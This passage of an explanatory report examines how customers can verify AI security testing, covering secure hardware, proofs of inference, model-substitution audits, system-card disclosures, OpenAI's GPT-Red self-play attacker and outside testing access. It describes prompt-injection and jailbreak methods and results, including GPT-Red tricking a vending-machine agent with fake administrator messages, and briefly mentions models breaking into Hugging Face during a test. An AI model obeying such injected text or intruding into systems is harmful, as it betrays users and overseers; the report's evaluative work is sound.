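The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, on Amazon's secure hardware. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), about 48 times the $0.12 price on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for an ordinary processor without the secure environment, so most of the extra cost came from not using a graphics chip.

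To fit the model into memory, the researchers also quantized it to 4 bits per number. The quantized version scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the fuller version on the graphics chip. The hardware can prove that the quantized version came from the fuller one, but not that the two resist attacks equally well. A developer that tests the quantized version and sells the fuller one has therefore not tested the configuration it sells.

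Newer hardware has removed much of this problem. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the inability to run secure computing across several graphics chips at once as a central limitation. Two months later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported running a model with 229 billion parameters on four and eight chips, with slowdowns of about 1.5 and 3 percent. The largest model it covered had 397 billion parameters. Badly configured software ran 30 to 40 percent slower.

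Both work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may have an interest in a low figure, but Cai and colleagues had already measured a loss of 2.9 percent on an older chip under heavy load. Performance loss is therefore no longer a good argument against secure hardware, although *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. The agenda lists partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic to close that gap.

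Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed that the protection works. Customers have to trust the company that makes the hardware, because its key signs the attestations. They also have to trust that nobody has broken the hardware's protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns of attackers who infer secrets from a chip's power use or timing, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on secure environments. They suggest running a test on hardware from several makers, so that a customer can choose which maker to trust. But the model and questions are then exposed if any one of those systems fails.

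A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to test results. A developer commits to its secret model by publishing a kind of fingerprint of it, runs the model on public test questions, and produces a proof for each output. It then bundles the proofs into a statement that the committed model reached a certain score. Anyone can check the statement without access to the model and without trusting a chip maker.

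Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that generating a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model, and an ordinary processor can check the proof in about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

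FlashProve proves less than its description suggests. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that by default each proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next one after a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check the random sampling normally used to generate text, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. A tester who wants to prove that an assistant refused an attack needs a proof that covers the whole reply, since a harmful answer can follow a polite opening.

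Sable, Solberg's own system, proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the stopping point. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that price, the email vendor could prove the replies to 520 attacks of this length for about $33. Proving every reply to every customer would cost far more, so developers will probably prove replies from tests before they prove replies from everyday use.

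Sable's proofs leak information about the model (they are not zero-knowledge), and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable also works on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary model arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. This version chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 percent of cases. A vendor would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or the proof would again be about a different configuration from the one in use.

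These systems prove what a model did, but the email vendor's product also includes instructions, filters and a mailbox. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to cover the hidden system prompt and the numerical precision too, but a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. If the vendor used a model to judge its attacks, it would also have to prove the judge's outputs.

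Verification methods that need less computation have drawbacks. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) lets a customer's laptop check the replies of a 400-billion-parameter model with almost no extra work for the provider, but the model's weights have to be public. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which a checker who has the model can compare with their own run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only sampled parts of a calculation, which takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof, but gives less certainty.

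### What outsiders can detect without the provider's help

Most customers today get none of these proofs. They can send messages to a system and read the replies, some through an API, which lets their own software send the messages. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes identifying a model from its output alone as unreliable.

Customers can't tell whether a model has changed just by asking the same question twice and comparing the answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that replies vary even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next token. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several providers at that setting, and the replies never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

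Gao and colleagues compare large samples of replies instead. In their main experiments, they gave the same 25 prompts to two systems and collected about ten replies per prompt from each. They then counted how often two replies to the same prompt had the same token in the same position. If A is the average agreement between two replies from the reference system, B the average between two replies from the tested system, and C the average between one reply from each, the difference is

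D = A + B − 2C

For example, two replies from the same system might agree at 12 positions on average, and two from different systems at 9. D is then 12 + 12 − 18, or 6. If the systems are identical, D should be close to 0. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates D each time. The tester reports a difference if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the real one.

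In simulations, this test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4 percent, or about three times in four for the typical change. It could also detect fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was unrelated to the test prompts. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave replies that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released.

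By Kaur's method, passing a test with 77.4 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate divides the odds that a system has been changed in one of these ways by about four. That is useful evidence for a dollar, but it assumes the provider isn't trying to hide a change. When Cai and colleagues took a fifth of the replies from a quantized version of a model and the rest from the original, the test raised the alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider. On smaller models, it had less than 20 percent power even when every reply came from the quantized version. A dishonest provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

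Some services show customers the probabilities the model assigned to tokens (words or parts of words). Cai and colleagues found that these are a much stronger signal of which model is running than text is, but the customer needs a copy of the model for comparison, and providers can withhold the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI showed them for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic showed none.

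Researchers who want to catch providers cheating on price try to ignore harmless differences in settings. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different underlying model in 78 percent of cases and a small change in temperature in only 8 percent. That second figure is a drawback for a customer worried about security, because a change that is honest for billing purposes can still make a test result out of date. For example, the researchers who got a Llama 2 model to answer forbidden questions by repeating them had used a setting that made its replies more random.

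The choice of prompts matters for the same reason. If the email vendor removes a filter that stops hostile emails, the assistant will still summarize ordinary emails as before, so a comparison based on ordinary emails will not detect the change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of AI models, used jailbreak prompts in two of its four test sets. It also warns that passing the comparison does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled replies.

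A customer can check whether a product has changed without having the model's weights. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference sample can come from the same service at an earlier date. On the day they finish, the email vendor's outside testers could save a few hundred of the assistant's replies to ordinary and hostile emails. A customer could send the same emails in March and compare the replies. A clear difference would be a good reason to ask the vendor for a new test, although it would not show what had changed or whether the assistant had become less secure.

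### A perfect proof of a bad test

Each of these methods can at best prove that someone ran a particular test on a particular system. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on verification published by FAR.AI, describes how proving which version is running lets an auditor or user tell whether it is the version that third parties evaluated or a modified one for which the results are no longer valid. Such proof does not show whether the original evaluation was good.

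For example, secure hardware would issue a valid attestation for a clean AdvBench run on the rented model, or for a scan of a test account with outgoing mail switched off. Such mistakes are harder to spot when the test questions are secret, because keeping them from the developer also keeps them from customers.

The vendor could run the same attacks in the same hardware against a deliberately weakened assistant, as a positive control, and publish the signed results of both tests. If the attacks succeed against the weakened assistant but not the real one, a customer has proof that the test could find at least that weakness. Someone still has to read the attacks and decide whether a real attacker would use anything like them.

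## What developers publish about their testing, with OpenAI's GPT-Red as the main case

Customers can read the system card, the document in which a developer reports tests of a model at release, but few will receive a signed test log or a cryptographic proof. Recent cards include a lot about attacks, but they often omit some of the numbers a reader needs to judge a test that found no problems.

### What the latest reports contain

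Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Claude Mythos, which is available only to vetted organizations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The June 2026 system card for version 5 is 319 pages long. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card, reports that adaptive attacks on the model as a coding agent succeeded 0.41 percent of the time, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

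Digital Applied's summary does not make clear whether 0.41 percent is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked or the share of all individual attempts that worked. In the second case, if every attempt has the same chance of working, the attacker would break about 56 percent of scenarios.

Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, are easier for a customer to use because they show how much persistence helps an attacker, how much the safeguards help the defender, and how strongly both depend on the setting. According to the blog SuperAlign, injections succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt against an agent that clicks and types on a screen. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding setting, the rate was zero after 200 attempts.

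In early 2026 VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only Anthropic published results for 1 to 200 attempts and for safeguards on and off. OpenAI has since disclosed more in its GPT-6 Astra card, which gives 95 percent confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests and reports how often outside prompt injections succeed within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. OpenAI has also dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. One of them, "Connectors", was probably the test closest to the email assistant, since OpenAI uses that word for links to services such as Gmail.

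Google writes that automated red teaming "helped significantly increase" Gemini's protection against prompt injection, but readers can't assess that claim without the rates before and after. Google DeepMind's research papers are more informative. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how the company tests Gemini's resistance to attack, and SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defenses in 16 of 24 cases. Kurakin and colleagues specify the attacker, the attempts, the success rule and the number of scenarios in their study of Gemini 4 Argon.

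The table brings together what the three developers have disclosed in these cards and papers.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Shade, for prompt injection | GPT-Red and other in-house attacker models | Automated red teaming; a group of 16 AI agents in 2026 |
| Attacker | Adaptive | Adaptive in its own tests; saved attacks in the outside test | Adaptive, with notes shared between agents |
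| Attempts | 1 to 200 | 1, 10 and 15 in the outside test; no total for GPT-Red's attacks | Up to 320 per scenario |
| Judge | Severity levels for jailbreaks | Programs and judge models | A rule: the right tool call with nearly every detail correct |
| Failures | Percentages | Percentages | Percentages of 100 scenarios |
| Fixes | New standing instructions for some harms | Training on GPT-Red's attacks; better filters | Training on the attacks its tools find |

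The entries about fixes are the least specific. For example, OpenAI says it improved GPT-5.6's safeguards to cover more of the universal jailbreaks that automated red teaming had found. Penligent reports that four private red-teaming organizations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and that OpenAI says it mitigated their findings before launch. Penligent points out that OpenAI's statement covers the findings it received and reproduced, and does not show that variants of those attacks also fail.

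Developers and outsiders can also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Readers need to know what counts as critical and how hard people looked. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. Outsiders can't settle such a disagreement unless the developer has published its definition of success beforehand.

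A model's name does not always identify its version. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna under the same names but kept using the July versions in two of its products, Codex and Work. If a vendor says only that its assistant runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, outsiders can't tell from that whether it uses the July or August version.

### One exact count in nine documents

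Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the newest from May 2025, and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. It comes from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in 4 of 328 test cases.

The four prompts that produced harmful responses are 1.2 percent of the prompts tested, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and counted failures by prompt. Users receive responses, so they would want the rate per response, which the card doesn't give. If all the harmful responses came from those four prompts, there were between 4 and 20 of them, and the rate is between 0.24 and 1.2 percent. The best figure in the nine documents is therefore uncertain by a factor of five,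 because the card omits the number of harmful responses, which Anthropic had.

Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it covers none of the 2026 cards. Some of those cards do better. For example, the Astra card includes intervals.

Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for reporting a clean result. Most developers will not fill in 22 entries, and a reader can calculate several of them from the others. The following seven facts would be enough to weigh a clean result:

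1. The exact version of the system, the date of the test, and which safeguards were active.
2. Who or what attacked, what the attacker could see, and whether the developer had trained the system against that attacker.
3. The number of independent trials, and the number of attempts in each.
4. The rule for success, and how often the judge misses a real one.
5. The exact number of successes, including any that the developer has since fixed.
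6. How often the same attacks succeed against a system known to be weak.
7. What the developer has changed since the test.

The sixth matters most when no attack succeeded, because a broken test also finds nothing. Of the seven, only details of the safeguards might help an attacker much, and a developer can name the safeguards without explaining how to get past them.

How developers word their results also matters. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model never attacked decoy systems that testers had planted in a set of hacking tasks. It adds that this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary". The test concerned the model's own misbehavior rather than attacks on it, but a similar caveat would suit most tests that find no failures.

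### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is the best documented of the developers' in-house attackers. OpenAI described it in July 2026 in a research paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), and a shorter announcement, also titled *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI started with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used self-play to train it as an attacker. In self-play, the attacker and a group of defenders learn by playing against each other.

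The software picks a defender and an ordinary task, such as finding a document or handling email. It also picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of one email. It then gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside server. GPT-Red is usually shown the user's latest message and the original email.

GPT-Red then drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. A tool puts the draft in the email, runs the defender, and returns what the defender did, often with comments from judge models and the probabilities the defender gave to its words. GPT-Red can revise the draft and try again, up to a limit, before it submits a final version. The practice attempts don't count toward the score.

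Programs and judge models check that the final attack follows the rules, such as changing only the permitted text. An invalid attack earns no reward. The software inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does the harmful thing, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its original task. The defender therefore gains nothing by refusing everything. The training algorithm then adjusts both models to make rewarded behavior more likely.

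As the defenders get better at resisting attacks, GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always beat the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each one's weak points.

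The whole run used about as much computing as the final training stage of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

### How good an attacker it is

OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition and had GPT-Red attack an older model, GPT-5.1, in them. GPT-Red had not been trained on any of these scenarios or goals. According to the announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, while people succeeded in 13 percent.

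The 13 percent figure for human attacks on GPT-5.1 is probably the success rate of a typical attack, since Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as an average attack success rate. It is unlikely to be the share of scenarios in which participants broke the model, because in the original competition they broke even Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 35 percent of scenarios. GPT-Red clearly does much better than a typical human attack, but the comparison doesn't show that it does better than 464 people working for three weeks.

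Part of the advantage also comes from practice on the target rather than from training. With no special training, GPT-5.5 wrote attacks that did about as well as the human ones when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the defender. Wallace and colleagues themselves caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

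In a second trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent takes orders over the messaging service Slack, sets prices and buys stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practice on before attacking the live version. It got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents, had the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order. The attack relied on false information that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

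In a third trial, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that were new to them. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones while GPT-5.5 stalled.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists it

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI ranked a set of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept back some sets of tasks, including all those involving agentic coding.

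OpenAI uses "direct prompt injection" to mean a message in which the user tries to override the instructions of the company that built the product, which is closer to a jailbreak. Like NIST, it calls the kind that threatens the email assistant "indirect."

OpenAI has published several results for GPT-5.6 on different attacks. The indirect rate comes from an August update to the GPT-5.6 card, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported. The last row comes from the Astra card.

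| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Who wrote them | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections | GPT-Red | 3.77% |
| The strongest indirect attacks and tasks kept back from training | GPT-Red | Between 11% and 50% |
| New attacks in the rebuilt competition scenarios | GPT-Red | Below 4% |
| Saved attacks from the 2025 competition | People | None |
| 1,810 selected attacks from the 2026 competitions | Gray Swan's competitions | 27.0% within 15 attempts |

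Headlines reported the figure in the first row, which is the least relevant to the email vendor. If the vendor's assistant runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, the relevant rate is the one for attacks hidden in emails, web pages and files, which is about 75 times higher than the first. TechRepublic points out that even this figure measures attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance that someone breaks into a real product.

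OpenAI also announced that, on its hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The announcement's text doesn't name the older model or give either failure rate. A sixfold drop alone doesn't show that the new model rarely fails, since it could be a fall from 60 to 10 percent or from 0.6 to 0.1 percent.

The result is more precise for "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which hostile text imitates a model's private reasoning notes and the model mistakes the attacker's words for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent. Both used the same kind of setup, so the older model serves as a positive control, showing that the attacks can succeed.

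OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's normal abilities. This matters because a model that refuses most requests would also resist most attacks.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. GPT-Red had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages, and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The tests contain mislabeled and ambiguous cases. The competition tested the model without its surrounding safeguards, so the results overstate how often a real attacker would succeed. Some attacks exploit the scoring program more than the model. In one, the developer's instructions forbade symbols and pictograms, the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation.

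### Which of the four claims the evidence supports

OpenAI has published enough detail to show convincingly that it ran GPT-Red. The paper describes what the tool is allowed to change, what information it receives and how the scoring works. But OpenAI has not published a log of the attacks and replies that an outsider could check.

OpenAI's claim to have found and fixed weaknesses also has support. OpenAI named a class of attack, trained against it and measured the improvement on a separate set of these attacks. Wallace and colleagues print eight randomly chosen GPT-Red attacks that worked on older models, with GPT-5.6's response to each, in the paper's appendix. The vending machine case is weaker because OpenAI had reported the flaws but was still testing the new safeguards when it announced the result.

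OpenAI says which attacker its claim covers and what rate that attacker's success stays below, but it doesn't give the number of trials behind the 0.05 percent, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. One success in 2,000 attempts and 50 in 100,000 both give 0.05 percent, but if the attempts were independent, the first result would be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.3 percent. Wallace and colleagues also report that none of the saved human attacks worked, but don't say how many they ran.

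OpenAI does not claim that GPT-5.6 is secure. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

### What a low rate means after training against the same attacker

GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested on attacks that GPT-Red had generated, so it could do well on the test whether or not it can resist other kinds of attack.

GPT-5.6 may have reached the 0.05 percent rate by learning to ignore instructions from people who have no right to give them, or by learning to recognize how GPT-Red writes. A customer can't tell which from the rate alone.

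The attacks and tasks that OpenAI kept back are a better test, and the model did much worse on them, partly because OpenAI chose attacks that had often succeeded. GPT-Red wrote these too, so they test the model on harder attacks and unfamiliar tasks from the same source, but not on attacks from a new one.

Other people wrote the saved human attacks, and none of the attacks worked. But they date from 2025, and attacks from that competition hardly ever work on several other recent models either. A customer can't learn much about any one model from a test that most current models pass.

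The most useful outside evidence is in the GPT-6 Astra card, where OpenAI reports its own test next to Gray Swan's for two successive models:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |

The two rows use different units, but that doesn't explain the difference. If every attempt had the same chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would be about 2.1 and 0.6 percent per attempt, an improvement of about 3.5-fold.

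Astra improved a lot against attacks from every source, and most against attacks from the family of tools used to train it. This would be expected if part of the improvement were specific to the attacker, but it isn't proof, because Gray Swan selected its attacks and covered a different mix of tasks. A customer who has to rely on one number should still use Gray Swan's. Even that number may be too low for an adaptive attacker, since Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions that ended in spring 2026, before either model was released.

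The best test would be a new attacker that trains against the finished model. In OpenAI's small-scale experiments, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. The next GPT-Red will therefore probably do better than 0.05 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could publish that figure.

### What an outsider can repeat

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself, so nobody else can rerun the attacks behind the 0.05 percent or the 3.77 percent.

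Outsiders can repeat some of the other tests. Anyone with access to GPT-5.6 can try the attacks that Wallace and colleagues published, although a developer can easily patch a handful of examples. They can also run TensorTrust, one of OpenAI's six direct-injection tests, which is a collection of attacks from players of an online game.

A research group could also build its own attacker. Wallace and colleagues describe the training method step by step, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a related way to train an attacker and a defender together. But an academic group doesn't have the computing power for one of OpenAI's largest training runs. Failed attacks by its smaller attacker would therefore prove little, though a successful one would still show a weakness.

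Outside testing of this kind can produce very different numbers from the developer's. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo examined GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at first and 78.5 percent in conversations of several turns. OpenAI's card for that model had no equivalent figures.

### How much secrecy is justified

OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red internal because it deliberately trained malicious skills into the model and wants to keep them away from attackers. This is a good reason. GPT-Red broke nearly every model it faced up to GPT-5.5, and the vending machine case shows that attacks it develops in a simulation can work on a live system. If attackers had GPT-Red, any business still running an older model would be exposed.

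Publishing the attacks would also reveal flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A developer can retrain its own model, but it can't repair every product that other companies have built on the old one. Secrecy also keeps the test useful, because developers could train their models on published attacks and score well without making them resistant to new ones.

Critics can answer that serious attackers have substitutes for GPT-Red. GPT-5.5 matched it on the easier data-theft scenarios once it had the same testing software, and Kurakin and colleagues have published a method for organizing a group of attacking agents. Kerckhoffs's principle also counts against a defense that works only while attackers lack a particular tool. But designers can follow that principle by assuming a capable enemy, without equipping one. Releasing GPT-Red would probably still help attackers, since it kept making progress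 on the hard scenarios where GPT-5.5 stalled.

These arguments justify withholding the model and its working attacks, but not the number of trials, the judge's error rate or the name of an older model in a comparison. An attacker would gain nothing from learning, for example, that 0.05 percent meant 50 successes in 100,000 attempts.

Developers also have options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. They can publish attacks after a delay, once the affected models are out of use. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of a sealed set of attacks on the day of the test, so that readers can check later that nobody has altered the set. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access, which would keep them away from attackers and out of the developers' training data.

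A developer could also lend out its attacker under supervision. Anthropic already gives vetted organizations a version of its model with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI could give such organizations access to GPT-Red. Alternatively, OpenAI could keep GPT-Red on its own computers and run it against other companies' products on request. The email vendor would submit its assistant with a test mailbox and receive the success rate, the number of attempts and a private description of each weakness. The vendor's customers would then have a result from an attacker far stronger than 520 fixed prompts. However, they would have to trust OpenAI to use its best attacker on a product that may compete with its own.

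## What independent testers can establish and what access they need

A tester that sells no AI model would not have OpenAI's conflict of interest. Either the email vendor or the developer whose model the vendor rents could hire one. How much customers can conclude from the test depends on what the developer let the tester see and do, how long the tester had, and who decided what to publish.

### What an outside test adds

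Outside testers can confirm a developer's claims, apply their own methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers.

It matters that outside testers use different methods from the developer's, because developers train their models against their own attackers. This may be why GPT-6 Astra improved much more against OpenAI's attacks than against Gray Swan's. Outsiders lose this advantage if the developer trains on their attacks. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, therefore keeps some of its test tasks secret. It gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't train on particular tasks. It also compares a model's scores on the secret tasks with its scores on the tasks it runs for developers. A model that does much worse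 on the secret tasks has probably learned the others.

An outsider can also check the developer's own figures. Suppose an auditor gets the email vendor's log, picks 100 of the 520 attacks at random, and finds that the judge correctly scored all of them as failures. The auditor can then say with 95 percent confidence that the log contains at most 13 successful attacks. Reading all 520 would give an exact count and might take a day or two.

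Outsiders can review the method of a test that is too expensive to repeat. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it asked outside assessors to review these experiments rather than rerun them because few organizations beyond the large developers have the equipment. The review took several weeks and changed the final procedure. OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. Reviewers can find flaws in a test's design this way, but they can't find a weakness that only a new attack would reveal.

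### What each kind of access can support

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Testers with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities of each token, and white-box access lets testers inspect the whole model and retrain it. The paper treats the information testers receive and the time they have separately from these levels. A tester with white-box access could still not know which filters the deployed product uses.

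| What the tester gets | Claims this can support | Claims this can't support |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | A stated attacker succeeds or fails against what customers use | The model would resist attacks without its filters |
| An early version | The developer learned of a weakness before release | The released version behaves the same way |
| The model with safeguards off | The safeguards stop a stated share of attacks (if the tester also has the protected version) | Skilled attackers can't find a way around the safeguards |
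| The model's reasoning and internals | An attack failed for a stated reason, such as the model recognizing the test | An attacker without this view would do equally well |
| Test logs, documents and staff | The developer's published figures match its records | New kinds of attack will fail |

A successful attack on the public product is strong evidence of a weakness, because criminals can buy the same access. Failed attacks are weaker evidence that the product is secure. Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on how many messages an account may send can leave testers with too few trials for a statistically meaningful result.

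Testers who can switch the safeguards off also get a positive control, which is a check that their attacks can work at all. If 90 of 300 attacks work on the email assistant without its filters and 3 work with them, the filters reduce successful attacks by about 97 percent.

For prompt injection, a description of the defenses may help a tester more than access to the model's internals. For example, the automated search that beat the MELON defense did better when it was given a description of how MELON worked. A tester who reports a low attack success rate should therefore also say what the developer disclosed about its defenses.

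Access is of little use to testers without enough time. Charnock and colleagues found that access before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Anthropic gave UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepMind's strongest attack on Gemini 4 Argon took at least 24,000 attempts, and a tester making one attempt a minute without stopping would have needed more than 16 days to make that many.

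Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels. They suggest black-box access with minimal information for a minor update, and gray-box access with substantial information for a much more capable model. They reserve white-box access with comprehensive information for cases such as a release that depends on the test result. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous abilities, but a customer can also use the principle that a developer should offer deeper access when more depends on the result.

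### Tests by the US and UK governments

In July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. In a post that September, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had received early access to learn how the system worked and then attacked the released version. CAISI found two conventional security flaws that OpenAI had thought nobody could exploit. By combining them with an attack that hijacked the agent, CAISI could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

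The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. A scan of the model alone could not have found this attack, because it depended on ordinary software around the model. For the same reason, the email vendor needs testers who know about mail servers and login systems as well as language models.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and had much deeper access. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, the internal rules they enforced, the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and versions of the main models that don't refuse harmful requests. The institute worked on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 over several months and produced the more than a dozen vulnerability reports mentioned earlier. OpenAI's engineers changed the safeguards between rounds of testing.

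Anthropic gave both institutes similar access to its constitutional classifiers, and wrote in September 2025 that they had found several ways past early versions. It patched some of the weaknesses individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards. For a customer, restructuring is better evidence than a patch that the developer learned from the testing, since a patch may block only one version of an attack.

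These tests are more than a year old, and UK AISI has since found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Much of what the public knows about the 2025 repairs comes from the companies that made them. Customers would have better evidence if, for each serious finding, the institutes published whether they had attacked the repaired version and for how long.

Private testers may have even less control over what they publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require outside assessors to get its written approval before publishing research. They also treat the outputs of unreleased models, and anything assessors discover with those models, as OpenAI's confidential information unless it agrees otherwise. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several critical reports have appeared after such a review.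 But a right to approve reports is broader than a right to correct errors, and readers can't see reports that OpenAI didn't approve.

SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release, describes stricter rules. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to suppress unfavorable results. SecureBio also states whether any deletion materially affects its conclusions. Contracts evidently differ, so a customer reading an outside report should look for the publication terms as well as the findings.

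### Five conditions for evaluators inside a company

In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised such evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of how OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

The AI Evaluator Forum responded to these promises with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on September 18, 2026. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the nonprofit research lab founded and chairs the Forum, a network of outside evaluators. The letter had more than 100 signatures when it was published and later more than 200. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several organizations that would do the evaluating.

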